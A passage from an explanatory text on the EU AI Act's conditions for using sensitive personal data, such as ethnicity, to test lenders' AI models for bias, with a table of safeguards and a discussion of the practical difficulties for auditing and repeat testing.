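| Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective | Try a test with anonymised records before using identifiable ones |
| Technical limits on reuse, with state-of-the-art security and privacy protection | Replace names with codes and prevent other teams from using the data |
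| Strict, documented access controls | Let only authorised testers open the data, and record who did |
| No transfer to other parties, and no access by them | Run the test without sending the data to the company that supplied the model |
| Deletion once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever is sooner | Delete the ethnicity data but keep the overall results |
| A written explanation of why the data was strictly necessary | Record why anonymised data was not good enough |

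This comes closer than any of the advisory texts to setting an explicit order of steps. The lender must first establish that it can't do without the sensitive data, and strong security doesn't make up for failing to do so. The safeguards apply only to the data it then uses.

Some of the conditions could make good testing difficult. A lender without its own specialists might want an outside auditor to run the test, but the ban on access by other parties appears to make that hard. The deletion requirement also makes repeat testing harder, because a model can become biased again after an update or a change in who applies, and the lender would then have to justify collecting the data a second time.

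The permission to use sensitive data also covers more organisations than the duty to test for bias. Article 4a doesn't require organisations that use high-risk systems, or those that develop or use other AI, to look for bias. Developers of high-risk systems will have to, but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendments postponed the high-risk obligations for many systems to 2027 and 2028.
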